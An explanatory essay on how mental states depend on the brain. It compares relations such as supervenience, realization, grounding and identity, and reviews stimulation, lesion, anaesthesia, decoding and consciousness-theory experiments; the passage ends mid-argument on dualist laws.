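# The dependence of mind on matter and the limits of reducing one to the other

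## Feelings, intentional acts and the ways they could depend on matter

The mind–body problem is the question of how mental states relate to the physical states of the creature that has them. One common answer is that feelings and thoughts rest on structures in the brain, but that nobody can fully reduce them to those structures, that is, show that feelings and thoughts are nothing over and above the structures. Whether these two claims are consistent depends a good deal on what "rest on" means. Philosophers have used it, or phrases like it, for at least six different relations. Some are weak enough for a believer in immaterial souls to accept, while one is so strong that it contradicts the claim that reduction is impossible.

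### A toothache and the wish to see a dentist

Suppose Ana wakes with a toothache and wants to see a dentist. The ache is a feeling, and there is something it is like to have it. It is dull, it throbs, and it gets worse when she drinks something cold. Philosophers call this felt quality the phenomenal character of the state.

The wish differs from the ache because it is about something, a visit to a dentist that has not happened and may never happen. A visit would satisfy the wish and a closed surgery would frustrate it, whereas an ache can start, stop or get worse but cannot be satisfied or frustrated. Philosophers call states that are about something "intentional", a technical word that has little to do with doing things on purpose. Ana's belief that the surgery opens at nine, her memory of last year's filling and her fear of the drill are all intentional acts in this sense, though she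 did not decide to have any of them.

The distinction between feelings and intentional acts is not entirely sharp. The fear of the drill is about the drill, and it also feels like something. Some philosophers think that even the ache has an object, since it presents something as wrong at a particular place in the jaw. It is safer to treat "feeling" and "intentional act" as two ways of considering a mental state, for what it is like and for what it is about, and to allow that one state may fit both descriptions.

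Feelings and intentional acts might depend on the brain in different ways. In *Précis of Mind in a Physical World*, Jaegwon Kim (2002) holds that physical science can in principle account for belief, desire and perception by their causes and effects, but that it can't account for the sensory qualities of experience this way. If he is right, Ana's wish reduces to something physical, but the way her tooth feels does not.

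### Types and tokens

Ana has an ache on Tuesday, and it stops when she takes a painkiller. On Thursday it comes back. She has had the same kind of state twice. The kind is a type, and each dated occurrence is a token. Tuesday's token belonged to Ana, began and ended, and cannot recur, so if anything came back on Thursday, it was the type.

A single token belongs to many types. Tuesday's ache was a pain, a toothache, and a throbbing pain of a certain intensity in a lower left molar. The narrower the type, the fewer other tokens belong to it. The same is true of wishes. Ana and her neighbour may both want to see a dentist, so their wishes are two tokens of one type. But if Ana wants to see only her own dentist, her wish also belongs to a narrower type that her neighbour's does not.

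Claims about the mind and the brain can concern particular events (tokens) or kinds of event (types). "This ache is a neural event" is a token claim, while "Toothache is such-and-such a kind of neural activity" is a type claim. The type claim implies a token claim about every toothache, since each would be a neural event of that kind. But even if every toothache is a physical event, those events may not share a physical kind, so the token claims do not imply the type claim. Kim therefore treats the two questions separately. He thinks that even after a scientist has matched every instance of a mental property with an instance of some physical property, one can still ask what has become of the mental property itself.

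### Correlation and causation

The weakest sense in which the ache could depend on the brain is that the two occur together. When Ana's tooth aches, certain cells in her brain are active, and when that activity subsides, the ache fades. Neuroscientists who look for the neural correlate of a conscious state want something more demanding, the smallest set of neural events sufficient for that state. Plain correlation is symmetric, so if aches tend to occur with the activity, the activity tends to occur with aches. It also leaves open why they occur together, since two accurate clocks strike the hour together although neither makes the other strike.

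Causation adds that one thing brings the other about. Decay inflames the pulp of the tooth, the nerve sends signals to the brain, Ana feels pain, and the pain makes her pick up the phone. Between any two events, causation runs only one way, and it usually takes time. It does explain something, because the decay is a good answer to why her tooth hurts.

But a cause and its effect are separate events. If brain activity causes the ache, then the ache is a further thing that the activity produces, and the causal link leaves open what sort of thing it is. Descartes thought that the mind was an immaterial substance, and he still accepted that the body acts on it. One case of causation also does not show that the same kind of cause will have the same effect elsewhere, since striking one match may light it while many other struck matches do not light.

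### Supervenience

From the 1970s until the early 2000s, philosophers of mind mostly stated their claims of dependence in terms of supervenience. The concept appealed to them, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supervenience and Determination* explains, because it tied two sets of properties together without requiring them to be identical or definable in terms of each other. R. M. Hare had used the word in ethics in 1952 for how moral properties go with natural ones, and Donald Davidson brought it into the philosophy of mind in 1970.

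According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supervenience* (2005), one set of properties supervenes on another when things cannot differ in the first without differing in the second. The entry illustrates this with a forger who copies an El Greco molecule for molecule. The copy differs from the original in its price and its history. It cannot differ in the arrangement of colours on the canvas, because to change that arrangement she would have to move some pigment. For the mind the condition is that no two possible cases are alike physically and different mentally. If we write x ~ᴾ y for "x and y have exactly the same physical properties" and x ~ᴹ y for "x and y have exactly the same mental properties", it becomes:

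for all possible individuals x and y, if x ~ᴾ y then x ~ᴹ y.

The condition above covers individuals from any two possible worlds, which are complete ways things could have been. This is the strong version. A weak version compares individuals only within the same world. It requires Ana and a perfect physical double down the street to feel the same, but it lets a double in another world feel nothing. Davidson later explained that he had meant only the weak version. The Stanford entry describes that position as hard to understand, and with reason. If different worlds can pair the same brain state with different feelings, it is not clear what stops both pairings from occurring in one world.

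The "cannot" in a claim of supervenience may mean "cannot, given the laws of nature". For example, the Wiedemann–Franz law links a metal's electrical conductivity to its thermal conductivity, so two metals cannot differ in one without differing in the other, but they could have if the law had been different. Almost everyone accepts that the mental supervenes on the physical in this sense. The Stanford entry includes followers of Descartes, who need only suppose that laws connect brains with minds.

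The stronger reading is that no difference is possible whatever the laws of nature are, which philosophers call metaphysical necessity. The standard test case is the zombie, a being physically identical to a conscious person but with no experience. Both sides agree that zombies would break the laws of our world, but they disagree about whether a world with zombies could have existed. A physicalist, who thinks that everything is physical or wholly dependent on the physical, has to say that it could not.

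### One brain or the whole world

On the most restrictive reading of the condition, only the physical properties of a person's own brain count, so fixing everything inside Ana's skull fixes her whole mental life. Philosophers call this local or individual supervenience, and it is easy to find properties for which it fails. As the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science observes, the shapes printed on a dollar bill supervene on its ink, but whether it is a real dollar depends on who printed it and where, so even a perfect copy can be counterfeit. In the encyclopedia's mental example, a hallucination and an accurate perception might have exactly the same neural basis, and then what makes one of them a hallucination lies outside the head.

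Intentional acts give more trouble of this kind. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supervenience and Mind* describes a person and an exact duplicate who both use the word "arthritis". In the duplicate's world, people regularly apply the word to conditions besides inflammation of the joints. The two seem to have different thoughts when they use it, although nothing inside them differs. Similarly, if Ana's duplicate grew up where "dentist" also covered barbers who pull teeth, the duplicate's wish might be for something different from what Ana wishes for, while the ache could be the same.

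For this reason physicalists usually state their view in terms of global supervenience, the claim that no two possible worlds have the same worldwide pattern of physical properties but different patterns of mental ones. But the Stanford entry points out that on a loose reading of "same pattern" there could be a world physically identical to ours in which Taylor Swift and the philosopher Peter Singer had exchanged mental lives, since the total stock of mental states would be unchanged. Strong global supervenience excludes this by requiring that, however the inhabitants of two worlds are paired, if every pair are physical twins, every pair are also mental twins.

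The definition of physicalism also needs adjusting to allow for the possibility of ghosts. Many physicalists believe that there are no ghosts but do not think them impossible, and a world exactly like ours plus one ghost that affects nothing would be a physical duplicate of ours with an extra mind in it. Frank Jackson therefore restricted the claim to minimal physical duplicates, the worlds one gets by copying all the physical facts of our world and adding nothing else. Physicalism is then the claim that every minimal physical duplicate of our world is a duplicate in all respects.

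### What supervenience leaves open

Supervenience is only a pattern of covariation, and it does not by itself run in only one direction. The physical does not supervene on the mental, because two things without minds, such as a washing machine and a paper bag, differ physically but not mentally. The area of a circle and its radius, however, supervene on each other. Every property supervenes on itself. It also supervenes on its own absence, because two things cannot differ in being red without differing in being not red.

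Necessary truths show more clearly that one thing can supervene on another without depending on it. In the Open Encyclopedia's example, the fact that 2 + 2 = 4 supervenes on whether somebody called Sara is wearing a black T-shirt. The arithmetic cannot differ at all, so it cannot differ without a difference in the T-shirt, yet nobody thinks the T-shirt has anything to do with the sum.

Philosophers noticed the gap fairly early. Simon Blackburn wrote of supervenience in 1984, "What is interesting is the reason why it holds." According to *The myth of the myth of supervenience*, Thomas Grimes was by 1988 calling the idea that supervenience explains anything a myth. Kim complained that too many theories that agree on little else can all accept it. Metapsychology's review of his book *Mind in a Physical World* lists the ones he had in mind: emergentism, which holds that mental properties are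 new features of complex organisms; the view that physical states realize mental ones; the view that mental properties are identical with physical properties; and epiphenomenalism, which holds that mental properties have no effects.

### Realization

Realization is more specific, because it depends on what a state does. Some things are what they are because of their causal role. A mousetrap, for example, is anything that catches live mice, and a spring with a bar can fill that role. Ana's wish to see a dentist also has a causal role. Her pain and her beliefs about dentists help produce it, and it combines with her belief about opening hours to make her ring the surgery at nine. On the leading definition, a neural property realizes the wish if its instances have the kinds of causes and effects that make up this role. Philosophers call a mental state multiply realizable if different physical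 properties can fill its role.

Functionalists differ about where the role comes from. Analytical functionalists take it from everyday psychology, our shared beliefs about what pain and wanting lead people to do, while psychofunctionalists take it from scientific psychology. Sydney Shoemaker instead defines realization in terms of subsets, so that, roughly, a physical property realizes a mental one if the mental property's causal powers are a subset of the physical property's.

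Realization brings at least the global kind of supervenience with it. If physical states fill all the roles, then a world with the same physical states and the same physical causes and effects will have the same roles filled. The converse fails, and a property that causes nothing shows why. Such a property could supervene on a brain state, but it would have no causal role for the brain state to fill, so on the leading definition nothing could realize it. (On Shoemaker's definition anything at all would realize it, because having no powers is trivially a subset of having some. The Stanford entry takes this as a sign that his definition does not suit such cases.)

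When a physical state realizes a mental state, the realization also explains why the mental state occurs. If being in pain is just being in some state with a certain causal role, and Ana's brain is in a state with that role, nothing more is needed to explain why she is in pain. It is a separate question whether a causal role captures how the pain feels.

### Grounding

Grounding is the relation people mean when they say that one fact holds in virtue of another, but not that the other caused it. Philosophers have long used such phrases with slight embarrassment. Gideon Rosen (2010) describes a general habit of using them to point readers towards a thesis, then dropping them when it has to be stated exactly. He argues that with a little tidying they are clear enough to keep.

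The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Metaphysical Grounding* (2014) introduces grounding with truck drivers who are on strike in virtue of picketing. Their picketing is part of what their being on strike consists in. It is only a partial ground, because a full ground would have to include further facts, such as that the picketers work for the company. Picketing is not identical with striking, since drivers can also strike by following every safety rule to the letter and slowing everything down. A quarrel over pay, not the picketing, caused the strike. The link is also more than a necessary connection, because the picketing necessitates that 2 + 2 = 4 but does not account for it.

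On the prevailing view, grounding runs one way, nothing grounds itself, and whatever grounds a fact's grounds also grounds that fact. Grounding therefore has a fixed direction, which supervenience lacks. A common example is the city of Beijing and the set whose only member is Beijing. Neither can exist without the other, so a test that looks only at which things must exist together cannot show which depends on which, but the set exists because the city does, not the other way round. Unlike causation, grounding holds at a single time, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Metaphysical Explanation* also notes. Jonathan Schaffer's *The Ground Between the Gaps* (2017) classes supervenience as non-explanatory and recommends grounding as a relation with the right structure to back explanations of less fundamental things by more fundamental ones. In Ana's case, the claim is that she is in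 pain because of what her brain is doing, where "because" is not causal. Whether any such explanation succeeds for feelings is disputed.

One fact can ground another even if the second would have held without the first. Ana's existence grounds the fact that something exists, though something would exist without her. So activity in her brain could ground her ache even if she could have had the same kind of ache through some other activity.

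Chris Daly doubts that the notion of grounding makes sense. Jessica Wilson objects that merely saying the physical grounds the mental leaves even basic questions unanswered, such as whether the mental reduces to the physical. Supporters of the notion also differ on what it means. Some want it to unify relations such as realization and the forming of a set from its members, whereas *Grounding And The Formulation Of Physicalism* treats it as one more relation, on a par with supervenience and realization.

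### Identity

The last possibility is that Ana's ache is a certain event in her brain, just as water is H₂O. She would know that event by feeling it, and a neurologist might know it by measuring it. As with water, it would take empirical work to find this out, and somebody could know a great deal about toothaches without suspecting it.

Identity holds in both directions. It explains supervenience and also makes it trivial. No two samples can differ in being water without differing in being H₂O, because being water is being H₂O. But identity excludes some relations that seem weaker. Nothing causes itself, and on the prevailing view nothing grounds itself, so anyone who identifies the ache with a neural event cannot also hold that the event causes or grounds the ache. The order from correlation to identity is therefore only roughly an order of strength. The table compares the relations.

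| Relation | Does it run both ways? | Does it guarantee supervenience? | Does it explain? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | Yes | No | No |
| Causation | No | No | Yes, how the state came about |
| Supervenience | Sometimes | It is supervenience | No |
| Realization | Not normally | Yes, at least globally | Yes, if a causal role defines the state |
| Grounding | No, on the prevailing view | Yes, for full grounds, on most accounts | Yes, or it backs an explanation |
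| Identity | Always | Yes | Yes, it explains why supervenience holds |

The entry for grounding has a qualification because some philosophers deny that a full ground must guarantee what it grounds. If they are right, two people could be alike in all the physical respects that ground Ana's pain, even though only one of them is in pain.

### The main positions

We can classify the most commonly discussed theories of mind by these relations. Identity theorists hold that each type of mental state is identical with a type of physical state, so that toothache is a particular kind of neural activity. Functionalists define each type of mental state by its causal role and hold that brain states realize it.

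Non-reductive physicalists hold that mental properties are distinct from physical ones but supervene on them with metaphysical necessity, usually because physical states realize or ground them. Francescotti (1998) states the distinctness claim as the thesis that no true identity statements connect mental properties with physical ones. Many functionalists consider themselves non-reductive physicalists, since a role differs from whatever fills it.

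Property dualists agree with nonreductive physicalists that there are only physical things and that some of them have irreducible mental properties, but they think the connection between physical and mental properties is a law of nature that could have been otherwise. Writers don't use these labels consistently, and Kim's précis treats "property dualists, or nonreductive physicalists" as names for one view. The two views differ only in how strong they take the "cannot" in supervenience to be. By this test, emergentism in the style of C. D. Broad, who thought of emergent properties as fundamental properties of complex objects, counts as property dualism.

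Substance dualists hold that the mind is a non-physical thing that correlates with the brain. In Descartes' version, the mind and brain also affect each other.

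## Evidence that feelings and intentional acts depend on the brain

Much of the evidence that mental states depend on the brain comes from observing what happens to the mind when the brain is altered or damaged. Doctors pass current through brain tissue or give anaesthetics, and strokes and diseases destroy particular areas. Researchers also record from the brain and try to tell from the recordings what a person feels or intends. Altering the brain usually gives better evidence of dependence than recording from it. If a neurologist chooses when to switch on the current, and the patient's hand tingles every time, neither coincidence nor a hidden common cause is a good explanation.

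### Producing feelings with electric current

Most of the stimulation evidence comes from people with epilepsy that drugs can't control. Surgeons implant electrodes to find where the seizures start. A neurologist then passes small currents between neighbouring contacts and asks the patient, who is awake, what happens. The neurosurgeon Wilder Penfield pioneered this kind of mapping in Montreal. The review *Deep Brain Stimulation of the Posterior Insula in Chronic Pain* reports that he got responses from 82 points in 36 patients on the insula, a fold of cortex deep in the side of the brain. Most responses were gastric, such as nausea or a strange taste, or bodily, such as warmth in the mouth or tingling in the hand.

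In *Intrinsic network architecture predicts the effects elicited by intracranial electrical stimulation*, Fox, Baek and colleagues (2020) pooled ten years of brain stimulation sessions at Stanford, covering 1,537 sites in 67 patients. Patients noticed some change at 573 of the sites (37%). At the others they noticed nothing, even when the neurologist raised the current. Responses were most common in the areas for touch and movement (55% of sites) and vision (52%), and least common (21%) in the default network, a set of areas most active when people daydream or remember.

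Patients might report feelings because they expect to have them. To check for this, the Stanford team ran 116 sham trials with no current. Patients reported an effect in 11 of these, five of them from one patient. This false report rate of 9.5% is well below 37%, although the comparison is a little unfair, since the neurologist often retried a site at higher currents when it had produced no effect. Later groups have used stricter procedures. In *Functional Architecture of the Human Insula Revealed by Causal Intracranial Mapping*, the patient sat facing a camera with no investigator in view, so that nobody's expression could give away which trials were real.

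Electrical stimulation of the brain produces pain and emotion much less often than tingling. The review of insula stimulation cites a 2012 study by Mazzola and colleagues, in which only 60 of 4,160 stimulations in 164 patients caused pain. In *Visceral and emotional responses to direct electrical stimulations of the cortex*, 16 of 697 stimulations of the amygdala, a small structure deep in the temporal lobe, produced an emotional sensation. The emotions produced vary widely, however. A 2026 study, *Function of the Human Cingulate Cortex*, lists laughter, tension, fear and panic among the responses to stimulating the cingulate cortex, a strip on the inner surface of each hemisphere.

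The low rates are weak evidence against dependence, because a current excites a patch of tissue indiscriminately and there is no reason to expect that to reproduce the pattern of activity that goes with jealousy. Whether stimulation produces a feeling also seems to depend on the patch's connections. Lyu, Allen and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Mapping of Bodily Awareness and Mesoscale Circuit Organization*, analysed 660 sites in the cingulate cortex and the neighbouring precuneus in 63 people. They kept a report only if the feeling came back on repeated stimulation and grew with the current. Sites that produced a feeling often lay millimetres from sites that produced nothing, but those that produced bodily feelings tended to have connections to the back of the insula that their unresponsive neighbours lacked.

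### Damage that removes a feeling

Stimulating a brain area can show that activity there is enough to cause a feeling in an otherwise working brain, and damage to the area can show whether a person can have the feeling without that area.

According to *Nociceptive Local Field Potentials Recorded from the Human Insula*, damage to the insula can selectively impair a person's ability to perceive painful stimuli. It can also cause lasting pain that has no source in the body. Neurologists have described patients with insula damage who have "pain asymbolia". These patients recognise a pinprick as painful and can say where it is and how strong, but they don't mind it, and some smile. Pain therefore seems to have at least two parts, a sensation and its unpleasantness, and an injury can remove the unpleasantness and leave the sensation.

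The best-known case linking fear to the brain is a woman known as S.M., who lost both amygdalae to a rare genetic disease. In 2011 Justin Feinstein and colleagues took her to a pet shop with live snakes and spiders, walked her through a haunted house and showed her frightening films. She reported almost no fear, though other films still evoked the usual emotions in her. Two years later the team asked S.M. and two other people with the same damage to inhale air rich in carbon dioxide, and all three had panic attacks. So the amygdala may be necessary for fear of threats that people see or hear, but it is not necessary for every kind of fear.

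Damage to the underside of the brain, towards the back, can cause cerebral achromatopsia, the loss of colour vision. People with this condition have working eyes but describe a world in greys. If the damage is on only one side of the brain, half of the scene loses its colour. Other patients have lost the ability to see movement but still see colour. Because each loss can occur without the other, a general dulling of the brain can't explain either.

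*Consciousness science* (Cleeremans, Mudrik and Seth, 2025) treats it as well established that the cortex and thalamus are strongly involved in consciousness and the cerebellum is not, although the cerebellum has many more neurons.

### Anaesthesia

Stimulation and lesions mostly change what someone is conscious of, but general anaesthesia can reversibly remove consciousness altogether in almost anybody. One drug that does this is propofol, which strengthens the brain's main inhibitory signal.

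A motionless patient under anaesthesia may still be feeling something. Anaesthetists can check by tightening a cuff around one forearm before giving the muscle relaxant, so that the hand can still move, and then asking the patient to squeeze. In 2017 Robert Sanders and colleagues reported that 12 of 260 patients did so after the anaesthetist had put in the breathing tube, which shows that unresponsive patients are not always unconscious.

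In 2015, Simone Sarasso and colleagues gave 18 volunteers propofol, xenon or ketamine until none of them responded, then sent a magnetic pulse into each person's cortex and measured the complexity of the brain's electrical response. Volunteers given propofol or xenon reported no experience on waking, and their brain responses had been simple. Volunteers given ketamine reported long, vivid dreams, and their brain responses had been about as complex as those of people who are awake. All three groups had been outwardly unresponsive, so the measure tracked something closer to experience than to behaviour. However, only six people received each drug, and the result relies on what they remembered afterwards.

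### Telling from a recording whether someone is in pain

Interventions show that changing the brain changes the mind. Supervenience is the converse claim, that every mental difference requires a physical one. Someone could accept all the evidence above and still think that two people with exactly similar brains might feel differently. Decoding studies bear more directly on supervenience, because they start from a difference in what people feel and look for a matching difference in the brain.

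In 2013 Tor Wager and colleagues trained a program on brain scans of people receiving heat on the arm. Across four studies with 114 participants, the program learned a pattern of activity that distinguished painful heat from harmless warmth at least 93% of the time. This pattern also weakened when participants received an opioid painkiller. In 2023 Prasad Shirvalkar and colleagues implanted electrodes in four people with chronic pain, who rated their pain several times a day for months. The team could use activity in the orbitofrontal cortex, just above the eyes, to predict whether a person's pain was high or low at the time.

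A decoder can succeed without detecting pain itself, though, because painful stimuli also grab attention, and a program may learn to detect that instead. Electrodes in the insula record strong responses to painful stimuli, and these responses often grow with the pain a person reports. But *Nociceptive Local Field Potentials* shows that they are not specific to pain, since sounds, lights and vibrations can evoke similar ones. No decoder has shown that every difference in feeling has a neural counterpart, and none could, since there is always some finer difference left to test.

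### Producing an urge or an intention

To produce an intentional act, an electric current must produce a mental state that is about something. Itzhak Fried and colleagues found examples of this in the supplementary motor area, at the top of the brain towards the front. According to *Consciousness, decision making, and volition*, patients felt an urge to move a particular part of the body at low current, and the muscles of that part contracted when the current at the same point was higher.

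Desmurget, Reilly and colleagues (2009), in *Movement Intention After Parietal Cortex Stimulation in Humans*, separated intention from movement more clearly. In seven patients who were awake during brain surgery, stimulating the lower part of the right parietal lobe, towards the back of the brain, caused a strong desire to move the left hand, arm or foot. Stimulating the same area on the left made them want to move their lips and talk. When the surgeons raised the current, the patients believed they had moved or talked, but electrodes on their muscles had picked up no activity. One patient asked what the words had been.

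The surgeons also stimulated the premotor cortex, which lies further forward and helps to prepare movements. This made the patients' mouths and limbs move, but the patients firmly denied having moved. So a current can produce an intention to move without any movement, or a movement the patient is unaware of. If the parietal patients had merely noticed a twitch and mistaken it for a wish of their own, some muscle activity should have shown up.

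The sample was only seven patients, all with brain tumours, though Discover's *Found a part of the brain that makes you want to move* mentions that in all but one the tumour lay far from the stimulated area. *Illusory Sensation of Movement Induced by Repetitive Transcranial Magnetic Stimulation* reports that stimulating the parietal cortex of healthy people through the skull produced no sensation of movement. Only one of Desmurget's patients had been stimulated close to the site used in that study, and it was the patient with the nearby tumour, which might have reorganised the tissue. But the magnetic pulses were also much shorter, half a second against four seconds, and a sensation of movement isn't the same thing as an intention to move. The null result doesn't refute Desmurget's finding, but it doesn't show that the finding holds for healthy brains either.

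Damage to the same region gives some support. Gore, Rodriguez and Baylis (2002), in *Deficits of Motor Intention following Parietal Lesions*, asked patients with damage to the right parietal lobe either to reach for a target or to name it, depending on its colour. The patients did each task well on its own, but when the tasks alternated, they struggled to respond to a target on the left if the response differed from the one they had just made. Gore and colleagues suggest that the damage affects intentions as well as attention.

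In 2013, Josef Parvizi and colleagues stimulated the anterior midcingulate cortex in two people with epilepsy. Quanta Magazine's *Inside a Brain Circuit, the Will to Press On* (2013) reports that one described a flushing in his chest and a feeling of determination, like getting ready to drive through a storm, and the other described something similar. The researchers called this "the will to persevere". It is partly a feeling, and its object is vaguer than that of an urge to move, since neither patient was facing a storm. But determination is directed at getting through something, so it arguably counts as an intentional act.

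Two patients is a very small sample, and the effect is hard to find. In *Visceral and emotional responses*, 74 stimulations of the midcingulate produced no emotional sensations. Lyu and colleagues, who include Parvizi, found "complex" bodily experiences, a broad class that includes the will to persevere, at 12.7% of their 660 sites. The two studies sorted patients' reports differently, so the numbers don't contradict each other. The neurologist William Seeley had noticed the opposite effect in patients with a form of dementia that damages the same network. They lost their drive to pursue even their favourite hobbies.

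Penfield wrote in 1975 that he had never found a place where current would make a patient believe or decide something, and he thought this supported the view that the mind is distinct from the brain. Later findings that current can produce an urge to move a hand do not strictly refute him, because an urge is not a decision. However, brain damage can produce beliefs. Some people with injuries to the right side of the brain come to believe that an identical impostor has replaced their husband or wife. It would be strange if a brief current at one point could do the same, because a belief, unlike an urge, has to fit with many others.

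### Decoding intentions and inner speech

Other teams have tried to read intentions instead of causing them. In 2011 Fried and colleagues recorded from single neurons in 12 patients who pressed a button whenever they liked and then reported when they had first felt the urge. Using 256 neurons in the supplementary motor area, they could predict the decision with more than 80% accuracy 700 milliseconds before the reported urge. In *Neuronal responses in the human primary motor cortex*, Noel, Bockbrader and colleagues (2025) studied a paralysed man whose implant detected his intention to move and stimulated his hand muscles to carry it out. Activity in his motor cortex largely coincided with when he felt himself intend the movement.

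Inner speech comes closer to ordinary thought. In 2024 Sarah Wandelt and colleagues reported decoding which of eight words two paralysed participants were silently saying. Accuracy was 79% for one participant and 23% for the other, compared with 12.5% for guessing. In 2025 Erin Kunz and colleagues recorded from the motor cortex of four people with severe paralysis or speech impairment and decoded sentences the participants only imagined speaking, with up to 74% of words correct from a vocabulary of 125,000. When participants silently counted shapes on a screen, the decoder picked up some of the numbers, although nobody had told them to say the numbers to themselves.

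These systems decode the sound or articulation of words better than they decode thoughts. Ana could say "dentist" to herself while wanting a dentist, dreading one or reading the word off a sign, and the decoder might return the same word each time. So the decoding evidence for intentional acts is good for planned movements and silent words, but still limited for wishes and beliefs about particular things.

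### What a neural correlate is

Neuroscientists can agree that feelings depend on the brain and disagree about which activity any given feeling depends on. The thing they are looking for has a fairly exact definition, which descends from David Chalmers. Let P be a kind of conscious state, such as seeing a face, and N a kind of neural activity. N is a neural correlate of P if

1. in a brain that meets certain background conditions, whenever N occurs, P occurs, and
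2. no part of N would be enough for P under the same conditions.

Chalmers originally defined a neural correlate of consciousness as a neural system. Polák and Marvan (2018), in *Neural Correlates of Consciousness Meet the Theory of Identity*, follow Sascha Fink in defining it as the activation of that system, since the same tissue can be idle. Because the definition requires only that the activation be sufficient for P, some other activity might also be sufficient.

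The neural correlate of an experience excludes background conditions, which a person needs just to be conscious. Seeing a face requires a beating heart, for example, but the heart is not part of the correlate. The line is not always clear. Researchers still disagree about whether the brainstem's arousal systems only enable consciousness or form part of its basis.

The second clause excludes causes and effects of the experience. C-fibres run from the body to the spinal cord, and their firing helps cause pain well before any pain arises in the brain, though philosophers often use that firing as their example of what pain might be. Remembering a face or preparing to report it comes after seeing it. An experiment that only compares people who report seeing a face with people who don't will pick up all of this activity together.

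Francis Crick, who helped to start the search for neural correlates of consciousness, chose the word "correlate" because it is neutral about how brain activity and consciousness are related. Polák and Marvan think this neutrality should be temporary. They argue that a cause is distinct from its effect, so a materialist who says that a neural process N causes an experience P must identify P with some further brain process. That second process would then be the real correlate, so it's simpler to identify P with its correlate from the start. This is a reasonable objection to materialists who say that brain activity "causes" consciousness, but it assumes materialism and so can't help to establish it.

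### The Cogitate experiment

*Consciousness science* cites a survey of experiments on theories of consciousness, in which only 15% ended up challenging a theory and only 7% tested more than one. The Cogitate consortium tried to improve on this by having supporters of two rival theories and neutral researchers agree in advance on what each theory predicted and what would count as failure. Only the neutral researchers collected and analysed the data.

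According to integrated information theory (IIT), consciousness is a network's ability to influence itself as a unified whole, and the theory's supporters expect to find the relevant network mainly in the back of the cortex. In global neuronal workspace theory (GNWT), information becomes conscious when a widespread network, especially in the prefrontal cortex at the front, suddenly amplifies it (called ignition) and broadcasts it to the rest of the brain.

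*Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, 2025) reports results from 256 people. Of these, 120 lay in a scanner that tracks blood flow, 102 had the magnetic fields of their brains measured (MEG), and 34 were epilepsy patients with electrodes in place. They looked at faces, objects, letters and meaningless letter-like shapes, which appeared facing left, right or forwards for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds. Participants had to spot two targets in each block, so most pictures needed no response. The pictures were easy to see, so a missing signal could not be blamed on a faint experience.

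| | IIT predicted | GNWT predicted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the content is | The back of the cortex; adding prefrontal data won't help | The prefrontal cortex too | Kind of picture: both. Direction it faced: the back, with at most a weak prefrontal signal. Adding prefrontal data did not help |
| How it lasts | Activity at the back continues as long as the picture | Brief prefrontal ignition when the picture appears and again when it goes | Some activity at the back lasted, but not for direction. Prefrontal activity at the start, not at the end |
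| Which areas act together | Lasting synchrony within the back of the cortex | Brief synchrony between visual areas and the prefrontal cortex | The agreed measure supported neither. An unplanned analysis found brief links of both kinds |

The missing synchrony was the worst result for IIT, because the theory holds that the connections in a network help determine what a person experiences. Only 12 electrodes covered the early visual areas, compared with 472 in the prefrontal cortex, so the study may have missed something. Sparse coverage can't explain GNWT's missing ignition. None of 655 prefrontal electrodes showed the predicted activity both when a picture appeared and when it disappeared, although many responded strongly when it appeared, and electrodes in visual areas responded when it disappeared. According to GNWT, the workspace should have registered the disappearance because it changed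 what people saw.

Commentators disagree about how much this weakens the theories. *(Dis)confirming theories of consciousness and their predictions* argues that all three predictions were peripheral, because getting from either theory's core to a claim about particular brain areas requires many extra assumptions. The October 2026 paper *Beyond Cortical Signatures* attributes more of the problem to the measurements. Ferrante and colleagues foresaw part of the problem, and wrote that a theorist could keep the mathematical core and change where in the brain it is located. *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, 2026) has since set out a test of the same theories in monkeys and mice, in which researchers can record from single cells far more widely than in people.

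None of the failures is evidence against the mind's dependence on the brain, which both theories assume. Using recordings from electrodes at the back of the brain, researchers could distinguish faces from objects with over 95% accuracy, whether or not the picture mattered to the task. But those who hold that seeing a face is identical with some neural activity still can't specify which activity.

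### James and the brain as a prism

William James thought that all evidence of this kind leaves open whether the brain produces consciousness or only transmits it. In *Human Immortality*, a lecture published in 1898, he accepted that damage to the brain alters or destroys thought. But he distinguished a kettle, which produces steam, from a prism, which lets light through and changes it on the way. The brain might be like the prism, and admit consciousness from some wider source. Closer To Truth's *James's Plural Consciousness, Brain as Filter of a Wider Consciousness* explains that James did not claim to have shown this. He claimed only that we cannot infer that the brain produces consciousness from the fact that consciousness depends on it, and that immortality was therefore possible.

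James was right that the effects of brain damage on the mind don't prove that the brain produces the mind. Breaking a prism changes the light on the wall, as breaking a lamp does, but the prism only transmits light. Detailed dependence doesn't settle the matter either, because the details of a prism affect which colours appear where. A common reply to James compares the brain to a radio. Damage to a radio can add noise or silence a play but can't change the plot, whereas damage to a brain can change what a person wants and believes. This is a good objection to a version of James's hypothesis on which each person's thoughts already exist, complete, somewhere else. It is weaker if the source supplies only consciousness and the brain supplies all the content. But then little of a person would survive the death of their brain, and the hypothesis would no longer offer the kind of immortality that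 James wanted to leave room for.

The hypothesis would gain support if people sometimes knew things that could not have reached them through the senses. James was interested in such reports about a medium, Leonora Piper, but later psychical research has not produced reliable results. The hypothesis would also gain support if consciousness sometimes expanded as the brain did less, as it might if the brain were a filter. Some defenders cite a 2012 study in which psilocybin, the drug in magic mushrooms, reduced blood flow in several brain areas. But blood flow is an indirect measure of brain activity, and a later study found that psychedelics made the brain's signals more varied than in normal waking.

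A defender of the hypothesis can usually explain such results away. If patients remember nothing after anaesthesia, perhaps their consciousness continued elsewhere and the brain failed to store a memory of it. Such replies are possible, but each removes a testable prediction. Eventually the hypothesis makes the same predictions as the view that the brain produces consciousness, while adding an unobserved source.

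### Laws linking brain and mind, and the argument from simplicity

National Geographic's report of the parietal experiments, *Electrical stimulation produces feelings of free will*, presents them as a challenge to dualists such as Descartes. Yet Descartes's own view leaves room for such results, and the laws that property dualists believe in would lead one to expect them. Schaffer writes the general form of these laws as

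it is a fundamental law that, for all x, if x has physical property F, then x has mental property M.

Suppose there is such a law for Ana's toothache. If a surgeon produces F in her brain with a current, she will feel the ache, and if a drug removes F the ache will go, unless some other law brings it on. A decoder that detects F will detect the ache. The dualist expects exactly the results that the physicalist expects. In terms of probability, with T for physicalism, D for dualism with these laws and E for the evidence,

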